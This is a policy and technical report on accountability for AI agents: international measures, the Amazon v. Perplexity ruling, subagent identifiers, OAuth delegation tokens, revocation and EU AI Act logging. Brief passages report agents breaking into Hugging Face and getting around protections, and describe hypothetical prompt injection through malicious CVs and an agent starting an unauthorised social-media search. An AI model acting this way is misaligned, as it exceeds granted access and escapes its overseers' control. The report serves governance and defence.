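Several governments outside the EU have written measures specifically for AI agents. Most are voluntary guidance, drafts or requests for evidence. A US appeals court has also sided with the developer in a dispute over a shopping agent that did not identify itself.

| Measure | What it concerns | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
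| Singapore's framework for agents | Risk limits, human accountability and technical controls | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| Australian committee's recommendation | Legal responsibility for what agents do | Lawmakers | Recommendation |
| US standards agency's project | Agent identity and access control | Organisations whose systems agents can use | Consultation |
| China's guidelines and draft standard | Agent security, including dealings between agents | The agent industry | Policy guidelines and a draft, with a mandatory standard planned |
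| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (US) | Whether an agent may use a website that has not authorised it | Developer of a shopping agent | Appeal ruling on a temporary order |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Access to large platforms for agents that users authorise | Large platforms and consumer agents | Bill |
| UK call for evidence | Agent identity and logs, among other things | Developers and deployers | Not binding, but will inform a statutory code |

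### Responsibility for agents in Singapore and Australia

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry, MDDI, called it the world's first comprehensive guide to help companies deploy agents responsibly (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The government replaced the January text with an updated version on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

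Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four things the framework asks organisations to do: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help people use agents responsibly. Identifiers and logs could serve both accountability and technical control, but the framework is not legally binding, so it does not oblige organisations to keep either.

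Compliance with the framework is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework covers organisations that use another company's agent as well as those that build their own. It would therefore apply to the employer in the recruitment case if the employer were in Singapore, even though company A built the agent.

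This approach works fairly well for subagents. The organisation is responsible, so it should not matter which running copy made the mistake. It is less clear whether company B's reference-checking agent would count as one of the employer's agents. The approach also does little to help someone who does not know which organisation to blame. The in-house agent registries that Singapore's cybersecurity agency recommends have the same limit.

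Australia may move in a similar direction. A parliamentary committee on AI published its final report on 24 November 2026. Its Recommendation 22 is that the law should be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent does something for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible (described in Neely, 2026, *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*). This is closer to the view of Hadfield and colleagues than to that of Arbel and colleagues, who would also let the law penalise AI-run entities directly. The recommendation has no legal force unless the government acts on it.

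Neely, an adviser on AI governance in Sydney, argues that if the agent can never be the defendant, the company has to defend itself with its own records. Someone who challenges a transaction will first ask who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. Many companies could produce only a chat log and the agent's own summary, which Neely considers almost worthless in a dispute. Neely points to ValiDATA AI's submission to the committee, which wanted five things in place before an agent acts: identity, authority, constraints, evidence and recourse. As Neely describes it, the recommendation concerns who must answer for the agent, so companies have to work out for themselves what records they would need.

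### Technical standards in the United States and China

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The agency's cybersecurity centre works with companies, universities and other parts of government to build practical security designs from commercially available technology, and the paper proposes a project of this kind for agents.

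Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems and act with little supervision. Authenticating an agent means checking that it is the agent it claims to be. NIST's project would adapt the systems companies already use to decide who may log in and what each person may do.

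This work is needed because many organisations still run their agents on shared access keys. A rejected candidate would benefit only indirectly. An employer with good internal records might give her a better answer, but the design would not require it to.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, but the project has not yet produced a standard. NIST has since released a summary of the responses. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it will now publish material and review feedback continuously instead of setting fixed comment periods. This should let the agency keep up with a fast-moving field, but companies have no expected date for a finished design. A US intelligence official also called for digital identities for agents in August 2026, but that call is not binding.

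China is preparing standards with more legal force. On 8 May 2026, its cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators jointly issued guidelines on agents. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that they cover security, technical standards and adoption by industry, as part of a push for widespread use of AI by 2027. Earlier Chinese rules focused on generative AI, filing models with regulators, content moderation and data. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first systematic attempt to govern agents as a separate subject.

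In July, Chinese cybersecurity standard setters published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that the authorities had also recently approved a project to develop a mandatory national standard.

If that mandatory standard covered the recruitment case, companies A and B would both have to follow it when their agents exchanged a reference, whereas they could ignore a NIST design. But a safety requirement does not necessarily make actions traceable. It could require company B's agent to reject suspicious instructions without requiring either company to record who sent them. How far China will require identifiers and logs depends on the standard's final text.

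### Amazon's attempt to keep out an unidentified shopping agent

In the United States, a court dispute about shopping has raised the question of whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon through the user's own password-protected account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a line in a web request that names the software making the request) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

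This identifies only the product, but Amazon could already identify the customer from the account the Assistant was using. However, Amazon could not easily tell whether the customer or the Assistant was clicking.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Its complaints went beyond the missing identifier:

- Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the central allegation, that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service.
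- Amazon also objected that the Assistant sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).
- EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds a commercial complaint. Advertisers pay Amazon to show advertisements to shoppers, so Amazon said it had to filter out views generated by AI before charging them.

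Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at the digital equivalent of breaking and entering. It also argued that the Assistant had done Amazon no real harm.

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. In the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had paused the order by 17 March, when *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (Weld, 2026) reported the decision.

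On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity was not accessing them itself. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

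The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling, saying it was legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. Amazon also lost on the other factors courts consider before granting an injunction, including irreparable harm and the public interest. The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, so Amazon may still pursue its claims.

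The court decided only that Amazon had not justified a temporary ban under two anti-hacking laws, so the ruling does not give agents a general right to remain unidentified. ChannelNews' *Amazon Loses Bid To Block Perplexity’s AI Shopping Assistant* notes that the decision is limited to the facts of the case. A new law could still require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon can try to detect and block them by technical means.

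The reasoning may also be less helpful to other kinds of agent. The Assistant worked through a browser on the user's computer and depended on the user's direction. If company A's recruitment agent ran on company A's servers, logged in to a job site from there and worked for several days without further instructions, the job site would have a stronger argument that company A itself was accessing the site's computers.

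The ruling also does not settle who would be accountable if the Assistant bought the wrong thing. The user accessed the website, which is relevant, but Perplexity's instructions could still cause a mistaken purchase.

### A US bill to let agents in

Perplexity had an incentive not to identify the Assistant, because Amazon would have blocked it. A bill by Senator Mark Warner could weaken that incentive by requiring large platforms to accept agents that their users have authorised.

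On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. His office's press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), presents it as a way to open up the market for consumer agents while protecting privacy, security and fair competition.

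FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes the June draft, which would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US users a month in social media, e-commerce, personal finance or AI services. These platforms would have to maintain interfaces that let users delegate the management of accounts and transactions to "custodial user agents", which would have their own duties.

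The bill is mainly about access, but this kind of access requires some form of identification, because a platform cannot honour a user's authorisation unless it can tell which agent the user has authorised. An agent would also have more reason to identify itself if doing so gained it access, so combining access with identification seems more likely to work than a duty to identify alone. The result would depend heavily on when a platform could still refuse an agent, for example on security grounds.

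In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Goodman argues that access matters because agents could let platforms control what people do, as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. Independent agents could instead help users resist the platforms, for instance by getting past designs that manipulate their choices.

Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited the breach when presenting the bill. The bill would probably not have covered the about 700 agents that carried out the attack, because OpenAI was testing them at the time and the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes the bill as establishing rights and responsibilities for consumer-facing agents. It would probably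 not cover company A's agent either, because an employer is not a consumer.

The bill could affect some dealings between different companies' agents, because the June draft counts large AI services as platforms. A popular AI assistant might have to accept requests from a competitor's agent. Smaller services such as company B would be below the threshold. If Congress does not pass S. 5051 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

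### Logs and data protection in the United Kingdom

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has asked more specifically about logs. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on how companies handle personal data when they build or use agents. The call closed on 20 November.

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests from the ICO across six themes. Eight concern transparency, more than any other theme. Four of the 30 would be particularly relevant to the recruitment case if the employer were in the UK.

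| Theme | What the ICO wanted to know about | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, with tamper-evident records | Which subagent read the candidate's CV |
| Transparency | Summaries after each task, and audit trails of what an agent did and with whose data | Whether the agent used her reference |
| Accountability | What developers should tell deployers so that they can set out their legal roles | Whether company A or the employer must answer her questions about her data |
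| Automated decisions | How logging supports lawful decisions that have several stages | How the reading, ranking and rejection fitted together |

The legal roles in the third row are controller and processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor uses it on the controller's behalf. The employer would probably be a controller because it decides to recruit someone and uses the applications to do so. Company A's role would depend on what else it did with the data, such as using CVs to improve its product.

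The request about data security combines an identifier with a log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar combination. The identity could stay in the company's own files, as it could under the EU AI Act. A summary after each task would be easier for the candidate to read than a log, but Neely's objection would also apply to the summary if the agent wrote it.

The call also covers arrangements in which several companies' tools handle the same data. It mentions "orchestrator models", which direct other agents or tools, but the request about them concerns the legal basis for training them. The call has no question about how to trace a subagent that an orchestrator model starts.

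None of this is binding yet. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the replies will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law, so a company that ignored the code's advice on logging could find it harder to defend itself. In March 2026 the ICO and the UK regulators for competition, financial services and communications agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already cover agents.

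Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO has also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of particular agents. In some reported cases, agents had got around protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance. Neely (2026) noted in *AI agents*, on the day of the announcement, that the enquiries were continuing and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

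The ICO announced at the same time that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. These commitments came from a separate two-year review of AI model developers and include clearer information for the public and stronger ways for people to exercise their data rights.

The ICO can investigate agents under existing data protection law. Unlike the EU logging duties, this law does not depend on whether an agent's purpose is on a high-risk list, so it covers both an office agent that reads CVs and a dedicated recruitment agent. It is much less useful when an agent causes harm without using personal data, as when the price-monitoring agent flooded a retailer's servers.

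## What happens when an agent creates subagents while it runs?

In the recruitment case, company A's lead agent starts its subagents during the job. Nobody can register them beforehand, because the lead agent decides how many to start and what to ask them to do only after it has seen the applications. A subagent that reads a single CV may exist for only a few seconds, but an investigator may want to know months later what it did.

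A register of products would not solve this, because the same software can be a lead agent at one time and a subagent at another. As Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out in their draft auditing design, "subagent" describes an agent's position, not a kind of agent.

### Growth, copies and mergers

Suppose a lead agent starts five subagents and each of these starts five more. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agent instances. Another layer would add 125, for a total of 156. If every agent starts b subagents and there are d layers below the lead agent, the total is

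1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

For one job, Kimi K2.5 with its maximum of 100 subagents would make 101 instances, or 10,101 if each subagent started 100 more. A recruitment service that handled 1,000 vacancies a day with 31 instances per vacancy would create 31,000 instances daily, most of which would have stopped by the evening.

Copying subagents makes the history harder to follow. The lead agent might have one subagent read the job description and the hiring policy, then copy that subagent five times and divide 40 CVs among the copies. The copies share the same memories up to that point and form separate ones afterwards. If hidden instructions in a document misled the original before it was copied, all five copies inherited the problem, but if a malicious CV misled one copy later, the other four are probably sound. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know which subagent each copy came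 from and when it was made.

Agents can also merge, for example when one subagent takes over the notes of all five CV readers, which then stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that delegation can branch and merge, so it does not always form a simple chain. Chan and colleagues proposed that each branch of a chat should get a new identifier linked to the original, and the same rule works for copies. A merged agent would need a new identifier linked to all its predecessors. The sample records in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft have room for only one preceding event, though the fields are placeholders and could change.

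### Shared, registered or derived identifiers

The simplest solution is for all the subagents to use the lead agent's identifier. Some current systems are even less specific. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes deployments in which a single identifier represents a whole agent platform with many instances running at once. The candidate can still use a shared identifier to find an accountable party, if someone has linked it to one. But an investigator cannot tell from it which subagent misread her CV, and a service cannot use it to block one misbehaving subagent without blocking the other 30 instances.

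Alternatively, a registry could give every subagent its own identifier as it starts. An investigator could then look up any of the 31, even if company A had lost its records. However, each subagent would have to wait for the registry before starting, and the registry's operator would learn a good deal about how company A's agent works. The operator would also have little time to check each subagent, and entries that nobody has verified are of little use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has used a form of automatic registration that is open to any program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

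A compromise is to register only the lead agent and give each subagent an identifier that is derived from its parent's and expires when the subagent stops. The ranking subagent might be 2b09/7c41, where 2b09 is the lead agent. The blog post *Client instances are actors not new clients* argues for a similar division, in which a running instance appears in the credential it uses but not in the register of client software. However, company A's log may be the only record of what 7c41 was. If company A deletes the log, an outsider can trace the identifier only to the lead agent. An attacker who took over the lead agent might also be able to create subagents with valid identifiers.

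| Subagent's identifier | What an investigator can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the lead agent's | Which job it was and, if someone has linked the identifier, who is accountable | Nobody can single out one subagent, either to study it or to block it |
| Registered separately | Which subagent acted, even without company A's log | Every start needs a registration, and the registry fills with agents that no longer exist |
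| Derived from its parent's | Which subagent acted and which agents it descends from | The details depend on company A's log |

Derived identifiers seem the best choice for subagents within one company's system. An investigator can use the lead agent's registration to find an accountable party, and will have to read the company's log anyway to find out what the subagent did.

### How a subagent gets its authority

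An identifier shows which subagent acted, but not whether it had permission. A delegation token can show both. It is a signed digital credential that states who authorised an agent, for what and until when. Many of the proposals build on OAuth, the system that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password.

South reports that services often cannot distinguish an agent's request from one made by its user, because the agent simply uses the user's access. If the ranking subagent worked this way, the applicant database would record that staff account 118 had put the candidate last. A delegation token names both the user and the agent. In the recruitment case, it could work as follows:

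1. A member of the employer's staff logs in, gives the lead agent its task and approves the access it needs.
2. Company A's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, gives the lead agent a token. With it, the agent may read applications, rank candidates and book interviews for vacancy 2291.
3. The lead agent starts the ranking subagent, which creates its own private key.
4. The lead agent asks the server for a token for the subagent. It sends its own token, proof of the subagent's identity, and the permission the subagent needs, which is only to rank.
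5. The server checks that the lead agent's token is valid and that the request does not go beyond it. It then signs a narrower token tied to the subagent's key.
6. The subagent sends the token to the applicant database, proves that it holds the key and writes the ranking.

The exchange in steps 4 and 5 uses an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The key protects against theft, as it does for agent identifiers. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares ordinary OAuth tokens, which lack this protection, to cash.

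### A token with a nested "act" claim

A simplified token for the ranking subagent might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-a-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "employer-staff-118",
  "aud": "applicant-database",
  "scope": "rank-candidates:vacancy-2291",
  "exp": "2026-11-12T10:30:00Z",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ranking-subagent-7c41",
    "act": {
      "sub": "lead-agent-2b09"
    }
  }
}
```

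Each item is a "claim", a statement the issuer makes by signing the token. The first five claims give the issuer, the person the agent acts for, the service that should accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. A real token would give the time as a number of seconds and would also include the signature and details of the subagent's key.

The outer "act" claim, short for "actor", names the agent that is acting now, and the claim nested inside it names the agent that acted before. This token records that lead agent 2b09 passed authority to subagent 7c41, which is now acting for staff account 118. If 7c41 started a helper, the helper's token would add a third "act" claim outside these two, naming the helper.

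Under the Token Exchange standard, the database may consider only the top-level claims, such as the permission and the expiry time, and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are for information only. The database could refuse the request because 7c41 is on a list of blocked agents, but it could not accept an otherwise invalid request just because a trusted lead agent is among the earlier actors.

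This caution is sensible, because the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step. The history is only as reliable as the servers that assembled it, and here the server belongs to company A, which may be the party under investigation. An agent that exchanges its token twice may also appear twice in the chain, and the standard does not specify whether the server should keep both entries. If all 31 instances shared one identifier, the chain would repeat that identifier at every step.

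Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six sets of rules for building and checking these chains. The sets differ in how many actors a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify the chain or has to trust the issuer's account of it. Verification would help an outside investigator most, because company A could no longer rewrite the sequence of agents undetected. It would not show whether the lead agent had good reason to start the ranking subagent.

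### Narrowing authority at each step

A subagent's permissions should be a subset of those held by the agent that started it, and its token should expire no later than that agent's. But services often cannot verify this. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, frequently only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent in the chain from exceeding the authority of an earlier one. The token above shows that the ranking subagent may rank candidates, but the applicant database cannot use it to check whether the lead agent ever had that permission.

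If the log records each delegation, an auditor can later check whether a subagent's authority stayed within that of the agent that created it. In one sample record in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, an agent has permission to write to a calendar until 11:00. In another, it gives a subagent permission to send email until 10:30. The expiry time is within the agent's limit. The permission to send email is not, unless the agent had other authority that the samples leave out. An auditor with only the subagent's record would not notice the discrepancy.

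South describes two ways to narrow a token. One is the exchange described above, in which a central server issues every new token. This gives company A control and makes tokens easier to revoke, but each start takes a little longer. The other lets the lead agent narrow its own token without contacting the server. Macaroons, one format that allows this, use a chain of codes:

sₙ = MAC(sₙ₋₁, cₙ)

Here cₙ is a new restriction, such as "vacancy 2291 only", and MAC is a function that calculates a short code from a secret key and a text. The key is the previous code, sₙ₋₁. The lead agent adds the restriction, calculates the new code and passes only that code to the subagent. The subagent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove any, because it cannot recover the earlier code from the new one. The issuer has the original key, so it can check the final code by recalculating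 the whole series.

*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests authorising a lead agent's subagents as a group. This could avoid many separate authorisation requests in a job with 31 instances. But if every member of the group received the same permissions, the subagent that reads CVs could also write rankings, and a malicious CV that misled it could do more damage.

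Numerical limits need special care because copying them to subagents can multiply the total allowed. Suppose a shopping agent may spend €100 and starts five subagents, each with a limit of €100. No subagent exceeds its parent's limit, but together they could spend €500. To prevent this, someone has to divide the €100 among them, or a central service has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, identify "aggregation bounds", or limits on what separately permitted actions can add up to, as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

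Narrow permissions also do nothing to improve a subagent's judgement. The ranking subagent stayed within its authority when it put the wrong candidate last.

### Expiry and revocation partway down a chain

The permission in sample log entry 412 lasts until 30 November, but the token above expires at 10:30 on the morning of the ranking. This short lifetime limits what a thief or a malfunctioning subagent can do with the token. If the job takes longer, the subagent needs a new token, and the server can then check that the employer has not withdrawn the permission.

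Sometimes it is too dangerous to wait for a token to expire. Suppose a malicious document takes over one of the five first-level subagents in the 31-instance job, and company A revokes its token. That subagent's five subagents have separate tokens and may be following its corrupted instructions. They need to stop too, which leaves 25 instances running.

If a central server issued all six tokens, it can find and revoke them. But a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until someone tells it to stop. If agents narrow the tokens themselves, the issuer may not know that the five lower subagents exist. South calls revocation in such systems a critical and largely unsolved problem.

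The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a partial remedy. Systems can use this protocol to notify each other of security events almost immediately, so one could alert the applicant database when a token was revoked. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, because a fast agent can do a great deal in five minutes. A limit of 40 uses would bound the damage even if news of the revocation arrived late. But if the subagent copied itself and the token, all the copies would have to draw on the same count. Otherwise the limit would multiply, like the shopping agent's €100.

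Delays in revocation also matter to an investigator. Suppose company A had revoked the ranking subagent's token at 10:02:10, the subagent wrote its ranking at 10:02:14, and the database received notice of the revocation at 10:02:20. The subagent would have acted without authority, although the database had worked correctly. An investigator could discover this only from records of when the token was revoked and when the database received notice. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's records of permission changes would supply the first time, but the database would have to record the second.

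Revoking a token does not necessarily stop the subagent, which may keep running and use any website that does not ask for a token. To stop it, Company A would also have to shut down the process. Revocation cannot undo a rejection email that the subagent has already sent.

### The IETF after its November 2026 meeting

When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) met in November 2026, the proposals for identifying subagents and passing authority to them were still drafts. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group on 1 June that people had submitted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Seven concerned the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher said this was more than one person could process, even with help from AI.

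Fletcher also argued that OAuth needed a more capable way to represent agents than the "sub" and "act" claims, and saw a gap in auditing. Dick Hardt, who was promoting a separate protocol called AAuth, went further, saying OAuth lacked the right foundation. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick improvements to existing systems from longer-term changes that could take nearly a decade. That distinction seems the most useful for a company that already runs agents, because the company cannot wait that long and existing tokens can already record a simple chain of subagents.

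The working group's new charter, approved in June, lists "Complex Delegation" among its topics, including agents that act across several organisations' systems (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026). McGuinness observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A subagent's place in the chain could therefore look different, or get lost, when one kind of token replaces another.

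Another working group, WIMSE, deals with the identity of running software. It has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. The draft explains how to apply existing standards to agents, or extend them, instead of inventing new protocols. Adoption means the group has taken responsibility for developing the text, but does not make it a standard.

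In San Francisco, the two groups held a joint session on assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan reports that the standards community has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software, such as company A's recruitment agent, and one running instance of it, such as subagent 7c41. Flanagan also asks what information a service needs when it deals with a subagent, and doubts that everyone involved in a transaction needs every detail. The applicant database, for example, needs the ranking subagent's permissions, but probably not the identity of the subagent that read the CVs.

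Work on traceability is at an earlier stage. The IETF also held a "Birds of a Feather" session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). People usually hold these sessions to find out whether a subject has enough support and a clear enough scope for a working group. The IETF had declined an earlier request for such a session on 6 July, according to the history of Kuehlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026).

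The IETF agenda for November included half an hour of open discussion on the proposed group's scope and charter, with no presentations of draft solutions. Kuehlewind was to introduce the architecture, and other speakers were to present uses such as setting up cloud services in large companies. Participants were still discussing what a standard should cover, so company A does not yet have an agreed IETF format for its subagent logs.

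### One system under the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, subagents that serve one high-risk purpose are parts of one system. Once the EU duties apply, company A is therefore the provider of the whole recruitment agent, including any subagents the agent creates while running, and the employer is the deployer. Neither company has to assess or register 31 separate systems.

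Under this rule, Company A also could not leave a subagent out of the log just because it existed for only four seconds. If the subagent did something that Article 12 requires the log to capture, the system must be able to record it, and that record must also be kept for at least six months.

A subagent may run in a temporary environment whose files disappear when the subagent stops. If its log disappears this way, company A has probably failed in its duty to keep it. If the subagent could not write a log at all, the system probably does not comply with Article 12. Company A can avoid both problems by having each subagent send its log entries to permanent storage while it runs.

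### Must the log tell one subagent from another?

Article 12 requires a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose, though it does not mention subagents. There is a good argument that a recruitment agent cannot meet this requirement if its log lists every action under the name "recruitment agent".

Suppose five subagents each read eight CVs, and something in one CV misleads the subagent reading it, which then leaves foreign degrees out of every later summary. If the log identifies each subagent by number, the employer can see that all the faulty summaries came from the same one. Without the numbers, the employer would see a few poor summaries scattered among 40 candidates, with no obvious connection. The log is supposed to help people notice risks to fundamental rights and help the employer monitor the agent, and without the numbers it would do neither well.

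The opposing argument is that Article 12 concerns the functioning of the system, and under the single-system rule the five readers are all part of one system. Lawmakers listed specific log contents for remote biometric identification and could have required instance numbers if they had wanted them. Ordinary software also divides work among many short-lived processes, and it would be odd if the Act required a number for every one. Company A could instead record the CV, instructions, model version and output for each step. An investigator could then follow the candidate's application from start to finish without knowing which process handled it.

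This alternative is adequate when the subagents are interchangeable. If each subagent starts afresh, reads one CV and stops, the CV's number identifies the subagent well enough. But subagents that keep a memory between CVs are not interchangeable, because each may have read something that changes how it handles the next CV. The argument that Article 12 requires separate identification is stronger for these subagents, and stronger still for subagents with different jobs, such as reading and ranking.

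No court has settled the question. Company A would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading, since an extra field in each log entry is a very small burden. The field could hold a derived identifier. Even the broader reading of Article 12 would not require a registry entry for each subagent or a token with a nested history.

### Can an unforeseen subagent modify the system?

A substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. If every subagent that company A had not foreseen counted as a substantial modification, company A might need a new assessment because of a subagent that existed for 30 seconds.

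In most cases, creating a subagent should not count as a change to the system. If company A designed its lead agent to divide CVs among subagents and assessed it on that basis, adding a sixth subagent to read CVs does not change the system. The assessment could cover the kinds of subagent the lead agent may start, the tools they may use, and how many layers of subagents there may be, without having to predict each one.

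A harder case would be a lead agent that, without anyone suggesting it, starts a subagent to search candidates' social media accounts and pass its findings to the ranking subagent. Company A never assessed the accuracy of this information or the risk of discrimination, so the system may no longer comply. Company A could argue that this is faulty behaviour by an unchanged system, because its code, model and standing instructions are the same. That argument is plausible if the subagent is used only once, but weak if the lead agent saves the subagent's instructions and uses them for every later vacancy, because the system then works differently from the one company A assessed.

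Company A would have a problem either way, because even if the search is not a substantial modification, it is a risk that company A's risk management should have addressed. But the distinction matters for deciding who has to act. If the employer told the lead agent to add social media checks and this amounted to a substantial modification, the employer could become the provider. If the agent added them by itself, it is hard to see who other than company A could be the provider. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the instructions that led to the subagent's creation, as well as the record of what it did.

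Company A would do better to prevent such subagents from working. South suggests that an administrator could set limits in advance, such as budgets and the kinds of data agents may use, and have software enforce them. Company A could write its assessed limits into the authorisation server, which would refuse a token for any social media service. Subagents could still read public pages that require no token, so company A would also have to restrict which websites they can reach.

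## What happens when an agent calls another company's agent?

Company A can number its own subagents and decide what each of them logs, but it can't do either for company B's reference-checking agent, which runs on company B's servers and uses company C's model.

### Two logs of one reference check

Suppose company A's lead agent asks company B's agent to check the references of 40 candidates. For the rejected candidate, company B's agent emails a former employer, receives a reply about another person with the same name, and reports that the candidate was dismissed for misconduct. Company A's log contains the request and the answer, and company B's log contains the steps in between.

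| Record | Who holds it | How the employer could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the answer | Companies A and B | From company A, if the product or the contract allows it |
| How company B's agent chose whom to ask | Company B | Only if company B agrees or an authority steps in |
| The model calls that matched the reply to the candidate | Company B, and company C for as long as it stores them | Probably only through company B |
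| The email exchange about the reference | Company B and the former employer | From the former employer, once someone knows which one it was |
| One record that links the request, the email and the ranking | Nobody | Someone would have to assemble it |

When an agent calls another company's agent, each company can log its own agents, but nobody can join the two companies' records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a "broken attribution chain".

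The mistake could have started at either company. Company A's agent may have sent the candidate's name without her date of birth, or company B's agent may have received the date and ignored it. The companies may also use the same word differently. Company B might mark a reference "verified" to mean that the email came from a real employer, while company A's ranking subagent takes it to mean that the reference is about the right person. Both logs could then be complete and accurate, and neither would contain an error message.

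*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) rates four kinds of decision system by how well they can supply six types of evidence, such as the logic of a decision and any human override. A system of fixed rules supplies five of the six by design, while a system of agents supplies none in full. These ratings come from analysis using a framework from Solozobov's earlier papers, and they seem too bleak for the recruitment case, where each company could document its own half well. A more practical worry is that differences in log formats and retention periods leave gaps in the combined record. If company A keeps its log for six months and company B deletes its own after 30 days, a candidate who complains in the third month cannot have any evidence in A's log against B's agent checked against B's log.

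### What would link the two logs

A shared task reference would help most. If both companies recorded the same unique reference for each check, an investigator could go straight from company A's request to company B's email. Investigators could often match the logs by the candidate's name instead, but this dispute is about two people with the same name.

Synchronized clocks would help to put events in order. Suppose company A's agent ranks the candidate at 10:02:14 and company B withdraws the reference one second later, but company B's clock is three seconds slow. Company B's log records the withdrawal at 10:02:12, so company A's agent appears to have ignored a withdrawal that had not yet happened.

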